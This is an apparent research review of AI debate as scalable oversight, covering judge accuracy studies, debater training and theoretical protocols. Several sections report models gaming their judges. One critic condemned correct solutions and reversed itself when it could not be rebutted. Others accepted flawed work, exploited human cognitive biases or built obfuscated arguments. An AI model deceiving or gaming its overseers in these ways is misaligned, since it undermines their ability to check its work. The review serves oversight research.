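A majority vote is less accurate than the individual judges if they are worse than chance and more accurate if they are better, so an improvement that crosses 50% looks bigger in groups than in individuals. Individual accuracy among these 216 people rose by 13 points. If it rose from 45.4% to 58.4%, for instance, the formula gives 43.1% for the majority before the debate and 62.5% after, which matches the results above. Voting can still be worth using when judges are better than chance, because it makes verdicts more accurate, but the larger gain in groups isn't evidence that they learn more from a debate.

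Giving confident votes more weight also helps only slightly. After the debate, it produced the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

Discussion didn't clearly improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

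The researchers assigned beliefs to the model panels so that members with the true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. After a debate, the majority vote of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 95.5% of the time when most members had started with the true belief and 12.1% when most had started with the false one. Overall accuracy, which rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, therefore depends mainly on how many panels of each kind the researchers created. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, as the theoretical case for juries assumes, but copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same ones.

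The copies were less accurate when they had to agree on an answer than when they voted. Accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it, partly because panel members in the minority often gave in. Even when the panel didn't have to agree, 25% of members in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Members who were right gave in somewhat more often than members who were wrong, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the members were judges following instructions rather than debaters trying to win.

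Discussion did help mixed panels, whose seven members came from up to five different models and had different demographic profiles. Their accuracy was 61.3% before they read the debate, 58.3% after they read it, and 64.3% after discussion, a net gain of only 3 points. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different profiles made the discussion useful, and it didn't test voting in mixed panels.

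### People with strong views on COVID-19 and climate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many people have strong opinions. They recruited American judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. For COVID-19, these beliefs concerned the origin of the virus and whether vaccines and masks work. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. The consultant argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. The COVID-19 experiment had 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and each judge took part in several sessions.

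On both subjects, judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. On COVID-19, they were right 70.1% of the time after debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptical ones.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views and sceptics did about equally well after debates, but mainstream judges did worse than sceptics after consultancy. In the study's statistical model, mainstream judges' odds of being right after consultancy were 0.70 times those of sceptics (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10). The researchers suggest that debate may be especially useful to people with mainstream views because it exposes them to competing evidence. However, the test of whether debate helped one group more than the other gave a p-value of 0.13, so the apparent difference could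 be chance.

This experiment uses a different baseline from that of Carro and colleagues, so its results don't necessarily conflict with theirs, in which people who started out wrong seemed to gain most from debate. Carro and colleagues compare each person's answers before and after a session, while Rahman and colleagues compare people after a debate with people after a consultancy. The first table in this section allows the comparison between debate and consultancy for both experiments. Accuracy was 11.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy among people with the right prior belief, and 10.1 points higher among people with the wrong one. Measured this way, debate's advantage is similar overall in the two experiments, and neither gives good evidence that the advantage depends on what people believed beforehand.

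The choice of baseline also matters for model judges. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after debates, 19 percentage points more than after consultancies. Carro and colleagues found that the same model became less accurate after reading a debate. These findings can both be true if debate lowers this judge's accuracy and consultancy lowers it more. Carro and colleagues didn't test Qwen in consultancies, so their experiment can't show whether this explanation is right.

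Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly without a profile, 77.3% with a profile the debaters didn't know, and 78.5% with one they did. The researchers see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced systems. The result is odd because half of the profiles came from people with sceptical beliefs, and a person's age or politics shouldn't help a model judge evidence. The debaters were also copies of GPT-4o, so they were no more capable than the judge.

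The models were also not close substitutes for the people whose profiles they had. After debates, model and human judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 68% of claims, depending on whether the model had a profile. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The models and people therefore made some of the same mistakes, but many different ones. An experiment that uses a model in place of human judges could get the overall error rate about right and still be wrong about which questions people would misjudge.

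### Judges under deliberate manipulation

In the experiments so far, researchers told debaters to be persuasive but didn't tell them to exploit any particular weakness in human judgement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested the effect of telling them to do so. The questions came from four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most. The judges hadn't read the story, and the debaters could interpret its facts but not invent new ones.

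The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each story as a control, then made 64 altered versions in which one side used one of four rhetorical devices meant to exploit a known bias. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

Both sides used the devices equally often, so judges unaffected by them would have chosen the manipulated side half of the time. The published percentages imply that about 58% chose it. (The 188 judges mentioned at the start were a subset of these.) The 58% figure fits the shift of 8.6 percentage points mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant, so the evidence is for the four devices combined.

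Few people noticed the bias. After giving their verdict, 30% correctly said which side was biased, and 11% identified the device. Some of the 30% probably guessed, since there were only two sides. Those who correctly named the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have made them less likely to choose that side, or rejecting that side may have made them more inclined to call it biased.

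Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This resembles the small models' preference for the first argument, but the evidence is weaker because the order was fixed for each story, whereas Carro and colleagues showed their models every debate in both orders. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier.

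The size of the shift also depends on how the researchers chose their material. They tested each altered debate on six language models and rewrote it if none moved towards the manipulated side or any moved away. The result therefore applies to devices that had already worked on at least one model. But the researchers didn't adapt the devices to individual people or train a model to find better ones, so a system under pressure to win might have a larger effect.

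These findings are compatible with the gains from debate in the other two experiments, because the experiment on biases only compared manipulated debates with ordinary ones. It had no consultancy condition and didn't record what judges would have answered without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt them.

If only the dishonest debater used such devices, a shift of 8.6 points would always favour the wrong answer. That would cancel most of the 10-point gain among the 324 people who read debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, assuming the effect was the same on their questions. Consultancy might suffer more, since a dishonest consultant could use the same devices with no opponent to object. Researchers could test this by recording people's answers in advance, then having dishonest experts use the same devices in both formats.

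## What happens to judge errors as debaters get stronger

Most of the experts in these experiments had not been trained to win. If a developer uses judges' verdicts as rewards, the expert will learn from thousands of verdicts and get better at winning approval, so an error rate measured before training may soon be out of date.

Suppose that training the experts lowers the judge error rate from 25% to 20% in debate but raises it from 22% to 35% in consultancy. A researcher who tested only the untrained experts would choose consultancy. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to know how the judge error rate changes as experts become more persuasive. Proponents of debate expect it to fall in debate, because if lying is harder than refuting a lie, extra skill should help the honest side more. In consultancy, a dishonest expert also becomes more skilled, but no opponent is present to refute it.

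To measure the slope, researchers need a measure of persuasiveness that doesn't use the answer key. Most use Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn win rates into a single scale. An expert rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%.

### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

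Khan and colleagues made experts more persuasive without training them. They used a method called best-of-N, in which an expert wrote N arguments for each turn and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo had no access to the story or the correct answer. With 16 arguments, there is an 81% chance that at least one is among the best tenth of what the expert could write (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Some experts also revised their arguments in response to another model's criticism, but this helped less than best-of-N.

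The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY, and the judges couldn't see the stories. These are the accuracies with the strongest experts, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16:

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | At least 89% |

The accuracy figure for humans with the full story comes from the readers who tested the original dataset. Khan and colleagues expect it to be too low for their questions, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

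If the error rate with the full story is the lowest achievable, debate removed about 62% of the model judge's avoidable error relative to direct answering, and consultancy removed about 13%. For human judges, debate removed between 70% and nearly all of the avoidable error, depending on how far the lowest achievable rate is below 11%.

The human results come from 21 judges, whom the researchers selected from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In static sessions, these judges read a finished transcript, which for consultancy included questions GPT-4-Turbo had asked the consultant. In interactive sessions, the judges asked the questions themselves. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, but much more clearly in the static one (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Asking questions didn't help human judges in debates. Model judges did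 slightly worse when a model asked the questions.

The 953 human judgements in the test phase covered only 47 questions, so they are weaker evidence about new questions than 953 judgements on separate questions would be. Debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a separate set of 400 questions, so an unlucky choice of questions probably doesn't explain its advantage.

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models and ranked them in a tournament. They gave each debater separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters did better when defending right answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated.

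Consultants showed the opposite pattern. As best-of-N made them more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room for improvement on the wrong ones. But the debaters came from the same kinds of model, so this can't explain why debate had the opposite result. Debate probably differed because each debater's opponent also improved.

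Part of the improvement in debate may also have come from better evidence. The stronger debaters used more genuine quotes and fewer invented ones, so judges saw more of the story's text. That would fit the earlier finding that better debaters helped mainly when the judge couldn't see the text.

### A judge who agreed too often

Julian Michael and his co-authors object to the consultancy result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* because the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, although they were defending wrong answers in half of the sessions. A judge that agrees this often will do badly in consultancy no matter how well the format works for other judges.

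The objection has a simple mathematical basis. Let a be the share of right answers the judge accepts and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. If consultants defend each kind equally often, then

consultant's win rate w = (a + b)/2

judge's accuracy = (1 + a − b)/2

Since a can't be more than 1, b must be at least 2w − 1. For any win rate above 50%, this means that

accuracy ≤ 1.5 − w

A judge who agrees with the consultant 90% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time. Once consultants win most of their sessions, further increases in their win rate lower the judge's maximum possible accuracy. Debate has no such limit, because when two copies of a model argue, one wins and the other loses, so the model's win rate stays at 50% however persuasive it becomes.

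The errors in Khan and colleagues' consultancies would still have hurt a developer who used that judge. But the decline in accuracy may reflect one gullible judge rather than consultancy in general. The human judges were right in 78% of consultancies, so they can't have agreed with the consultant more than 72% of the time.

### Training debaters at New York University

By then, a first attempt to train debaters had already failed to increase judge accuracy significantly. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes this work, which took place at the AI company Anthropic and grew out of the original debate proposal and a newer agenda shared with New York University. According to Khan and colleagues, it used reinforcement learning on QuALITY questions, with one turn per debater and no human judges.

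Arnesen and colleagues tried again in 2024, first fine-tuning the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. This made the judge more accurate and better calibrated in both formats. Before any training, it had agreed with their consultants 72% of the time. After fine-tuning, it agreed with untrained consultants only 36% of the time and with fully trained ones about half of the time, so its errors no longer followed automatically from agreeing too much.

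The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned from transcripts of earlier debates, then from debates against themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the model's side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training then made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech. Consultants trained similarly, but without an opponent.

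On 433 test questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only studied transcripts. The trained debater beat the earlier version 82.5% of the time, a gap of about 270 Elo points, so the error rate fell by roughly 1.5 percentage points per 100 Elo points. The researchers found no relationship between consultants' skill and judge accuracy, so training no longer made consultancy worse when the judge was less compliant.

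The published p-value for debate's improvement is below one in a million. A four-point gain on 433 questions, with one verdict per question, couldn't produce a value that small, even if training had turned no correct verdicts into wrong ones. The test must have used more data, perhaps several verdicts per question, and it may overstate how sure we can be that the gain would hold for new questions.

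Arnesen and colleagues also added two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. Double consultancy uses two independent consultants, whose cases the judge reads together. These are average accuracies over all stages of training:

| Format | Judge accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
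| Single consultancy | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points |

Having a case for each side accounted for seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy. Only the other two points could have come from rebuttals or from training against an opponent. Judges were also about as accurate in one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttals, as in two-turn debates.

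Training against an opponent changed how the experts argued. Fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this estimate is very uncertain. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated their first. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, which judged the same experts without any special training. Its win rates for debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the preferences of one particular judge.

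### Training models to write better answers

In all the experiments so far in this section, the experts defended answers they had been given, so training could improve their arguments but not their answers. In 2026, two groups trained models that wrote their own solutions, with a critic to attack those solutions. This setup has two error rates, the judge's and the model's. The model's error rate matters more in the end, because Kenton and colleagues would discard the critic after training and keep only the model's first answer.

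The link between the two is less direct than it seems. In this kind of training, the model usually attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's reward counts relative to the average of the group. A right answer therefore earns more than a wrong one by

P(accept, given right) − P(accept, given wrong)

If the model finds a trick that makes the judge accept everything, right answers are no more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, so training no longer favours them. The same happens if the critic gets the judge to reject everything. Between these extremes, training can still favour right answers even if the judge makes many errors, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

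Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. They used two judges, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and the original Qwen model. In the shorter debates, the judge saw a solution and a critique. The longer ones added a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic. They compared both debate formats with open consultancy and with training on the answer key.

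The model's solutions became more accurate in every condition. With the weaker judge, accuracy under both kinds of debate ended up between accuracy under consultancy and accuracy with the answer key, as predicted. With the stronger judge, the results were hard to tell apart across conditions, probably because that judge could already grade the solutions almost perfectly.

Yet in the longer debates, the weaker judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often approved of the solution in its first turn and reversed itself in its last, when the other side could no longer reply. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but it developed more slowly.

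A hypothetical example shows how the solutions could keep improving anyway. Suppose 70% of solutions are right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Judge error rate | 19% | 50.5% |
| Advantage of a right solution | 50 points | 25 points |

The judge's error rate more than doubles, but a right solution is still more likely to win than a wrong one, so the model still gets more reward for being right. That advantage is smaller, though, and would disappear if the critic got any better at winning regardless of the truth.

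Wells and colleagues ran each condition only once and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They treat the results as an illustration rather than a fair comparison of methods. The apparent benefit of debate is therefore much less certain than the critic's behaviour, which they confirmed by reading transcripts.

**Kenton and colleagues.** The experiment described in Kenton and colleagues' August paper had more room for improvement, because the model hadn't already mastered its mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the share in the model's favour became its reward. These are the highest accuracies the model reached on held-out problems:

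| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 22.7% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single training run with the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher, the figure would be 37%. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates their confidence that debate's peak was higher.

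The study tracked the judge's errors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all verdicts are right and 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. The gullible Judge A and the suspicious Judge B from the earlier example both score 0.5. A falling coefficient therefore shows that a judge is getting worse, but not whether the judge is becoming more gullible or more suspicious. The coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

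Accuracy with the critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To check whether the two sides had stopped improving or were improving at the same rate, the researchers matched each version of the model against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The critic clearly improved only during about the first quarter of training, and the model only until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither consistently beat its opponent's older versions.

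### Why the gains levelled off

The critic seems to have stopped improving because it had trouble getting the truth across to the judge, not because it couldn't recognise mistakes. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solutions and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdicts. Judges in the logic debates similarly ignored sound refutations.

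The critic also learned habits that had little to do with finding mistakes. It complained about ambiguous wording and used bold type and capital letters, and late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was right. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning outweighed that instruction. Kenton and colleagues can accept a critic that lies, much as a court accepts a lawyer who argues for a guilty client, as long as the model's own answers improve.

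When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, it was easier to fool in every format. Adding a critic helped, and letting the model reply to the critic helped more. With that extra turn, the model became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. Elasky and colleagues, whose judges mostly gave the same verdicts with or without rebuttals, had left open whether rebuttals would be useful in training, and they seem to be when the judge is weak enough.

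Other ways of helping the judge worked less well than giving it no help. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. Asking the model to write its solution in short numbered steps lowered the model's peak accuracy.

A test with a smaller training set suggests why judge hacking is so persistent. With only 20% of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward. A model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on almost any problem, whereas each piece of mathematics helps with only some of them. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore have wide effects.

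### Whether the critic has to improve too

The case for debate training assumes that the critic gets better along with the model it criticises. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with best-of-N instead of training. For each of 28 coding, puzzle and formal mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the model chose the best of ten solutions while the critic chose the best of any number of critiques up to ten.

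When the judge saw only the solutions, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge favoured made the model less accurate on the coding and formal mathematics problems. Adding a critic reduced or reversed this effect, but an ordinary critique worked about as well as the most persuasive of ten. On the coding problems, selecting more persuasive critiques may have helped slightly once the model could reply, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell.

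In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that stayed fixed while the model trained gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. They conclude that the critic and the model must train together.

This could be because best-of-N only chooses among solutions the model would already write, separately for each problem, while training lets the model learn a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others. Training therefore gives the model much more opportunity to discover what a fixed critic always misses. Gould and colleagues recognise this limit, and say that a better critic may matter only once the model has learned to get past the ordinary one. Their method also costs about $500 per problem in model calls, which is too expensive to test much stronger selection or many more problems.

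### The judge's ability or the gap

Kenton and colleagues report that judge hacking got worse when they weakened the judge. That could be because the judge was less able, or because the gap between it and the model was wider. If the cause is the judge's ability, a good judge should remain useful to a developer when the next model arrives, but if the cause is the gap, the developer will have to improve the judge with every generation.

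Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training models of two sizes against judges of several sizes. The models had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and solved school mathematics problems. There was no critic. The judge saw a problem and a solution, and its confidence that the final answer was correct became the reward. These are the results for the smaller model with judges from the same Qwen2.5 family:

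| Judge's size | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

For a fair comparison, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start. Many of the wrong answers that the judges later accepted were fluent solutions with one mistake. One solution was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

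No combination of model and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points. The larger model gained 5.4 points when the answer key was used as the reward, so it could have improved more than it did with the judges. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with the answer key, so the judges can't fully explain its results.

To compare the two explanations, Wang had chosen pairs of conditions in advance. In the first pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge supervised the smaller model and a 7-billion-parameter judge supervised the larger one. The 3-billion judge had the greater lead over its model in both size and measured skill, so if the gap determined how fast hacking happened, it should have taken at least as long to be hacked. Instead, it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected after about 26 steps, compared with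 about 90 for the 7-billion judge. A second pair gave the same kind of result.

Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, but Wang says that 12 combinations are too few to show that the first relationship is really stronger. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they supervised, the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant for. The one smaller judge showed no sign of an extra penalty, but it was about as good at solving the problems as its model, so it wasn't clearly weaker.

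A 2025 mathematical model of oversight by Engels and colleagues supports the view that the gap in strength between overseer and system matters. They treat oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, each with an Elo rating. The overseer's chance of success falls as the system gets stronger. Debate did best when they compared several kinds of oversight at the same Elo gap, but a judge that stays the same while the model improves would still succeed less often.

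Both views could be right, depending on whether the judge is stronger than the model. The size of the gap between them may hardly matter while the judge is stronger, as in most of Wang's experiment, but may matter a great deal once the judge is weaker. Wells and colleagues now think that developers may want to use their most capable model as the judge instead of an older one. That would help on either view, since it improves the judge and narrows the gap, but a judge so similar to the model may share its mistakes.

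## Hard questions and fallible judges in the theory of debate

Better debaters reduce judge errors only if the honest one can find the flaw in the other side's argument and show it to the judge. On easy questions, debate has few mistakes to correct. On some very hard questions, the judge makes many mistakes, but debate doesn't help even though the honest debater knows the right answer.

### Debates about physics

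Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that have clear answers but confuse most people. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

Free-form debate didn't work well, even with smart, motivated judges. A dishonest debater could call a question ambiguous, or respond to it with another question. One who spoke first could also set up a wrong way of looking at the problem and fill it in with statements that were each true, which was hard to rebut. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the rules the team added:

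| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoids precise answers | Both debaters state claims and object to each other's, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| True claims add up to a false impression | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A word changes its meaning during the debate | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
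| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next claim to dispute costs a small part of the score |
| A debater overstates a probability | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

Cross-examination is the least obvious of these. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes between 0 and 10 (there are four), because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each list looks fine on its own, but both include 5. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask a saved copy of the debater whether "between" includes the endpoints. The copy isn't told which part is under dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that suits that part.

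Rewarding debaters for winning gives them a reason to exaggerate. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. A logarithmic scoring rule like the one in the New York University experiment removes that incentive.

### A false step that nobody can find

Under these rules, the researchers still couldn't stop one tactic, the **obfuscated argument**. It contains a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find in reasonable time. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

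To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim holds and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If five such subclaims are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one is false. The debater can then build on the false ones without knowing which they are.

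Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and the honest debater knows from experience that the conclusion is wrong. If the debater also knew which step was false, it could expose the error in ten rounds by saying each time which half of the remaining steps contained it, until the judge had only one step to check. Without that knowledge, the debater has to guess which half to choose, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

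The honest debater can truthfully say that at least one step must be false, and that any particular step is 99.9% likely to be true. But they can't name a false step or give the judge a reason to distrust one step more than the others.

Now suppose the honest debater presents a 1,000-step argument in which every step is true. The dishonest debater can reply in the same words. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw in the bad argument is 2%. If half of all such arguments are flawed, one that passes all 20 checks still has a 49.5% chance of being flawed. A judge who accepts every argument that passes will be wrong 49% of the time, and a judge who rejects them all will be wrong 50% of the time.

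The baseline error is therefore about 50%. The error floor is close to zero, because someone with time to check all 1,000 steps would find the flaw. Debate removes almost none of the error, even though nearly all of it could in principle be removed.

The judge would do much better if a false conclusion needed many false steps. With 100 false steps in the argument, a judge who checked 20 steps at random would find at least one false step 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough for a judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong.

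Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater proves that it has prime factors, using a test that doesn't find them. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those two claims about X must be false, but a debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. They don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find one in the dishonest argument.

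Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as the researchers could tell, debaters could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question under study. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

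This shows that the tactic is available, but not how often judges would fall for it. In free-form debates, the researchers were less sure that a dishonest debater needed the tactic, since evasion and ambiguity also work. Irving, who helped invent debate, says that experiments since the original paper have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. The QuALITY experiments seem especially unlikely to reveal it, because an honest debater who has read the story can often settle the dispute with a quote.

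### What the complexity theory assumes

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge is a computer with limited time, which on its own can solve the problems in a class called P. With one untrusted adviser, it can also settle problems in NP by checking a solution the adviser provides, as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that two opposing advisers let the judge settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. PSPACE is almost certainly much larger than NP.

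The search by halves in the example shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of a million steps gives a certain result, and Bob disagrees. Alice states the calculation's result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

The judge has to check only one step but must get it right, because a wrong verdict on it decides the whole debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the related idea that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability.

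The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano say that cross-examination extends the result to an even larger class, NEXP, but only under the same assumption. Most of the theoretical gain disappears if the debaters, like the judge, have limited time. Barnes and Christiano argue that the judge can then essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA, in which one adviser writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it, partly by random sampling.

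### Asking less of the honest debater

Later protocols try to guarantee that an honest debater with limited time can still win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras started with questions a person could answer by following a long but manageable procedure. Here is the basic version:

1. Alice writes out the whole procedure and its results, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
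2. Bob goes through the steps and names one he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work. In the 1,000-step example, Bob would check up to 1,000 steps and the judge would check one. A dishonest debater gains nothing from extra computing power, because the honest one can check every step. Another version allows for judges whose answers vary randomly. Alice states how likely the judge is to give each answer, and the judge can answer a disputed question several times to test the probabilities she stated.

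This solves the problem for arguments that an honest AI debater can check in full, even ones far longer than a person could read. It doesn't help when the debater reaches the right answer by a shortcut and the version a person could follow is too long to write out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address that case by no longer requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. In simplified form, their protocol works like this:

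1. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one the judge can settle. The verdict determines whether Alice wins her bet against Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice divides the flawed argument into ten parts of 100 steps each. Bob knows that one part is false but not which, so he gives each a probability of 90%. This casts doubt on the conclusion, which needs all ten parts to be true. To defend it, Alice has to bet that one of Bob's estimates is too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero. If she did know, she could bet on the true parts and win every time. But the method assumes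 that Bob has about as much computing power as Alice, so he should be able to learn what she knows and adjust his estimates.

The protocol also has to protect honest provers from unreasonable doubt. If all ten parts are true and Bob gives each a probability of 90%, Alice gains 0.1 on every bet, so training should raise Bob's estimates. But if Bob gives each of 1,000 true steps a probability of 99.9%, Alice gains only 0.001 per bet, which may be too little for training to correct. Treated as independent, those estimates imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is right.

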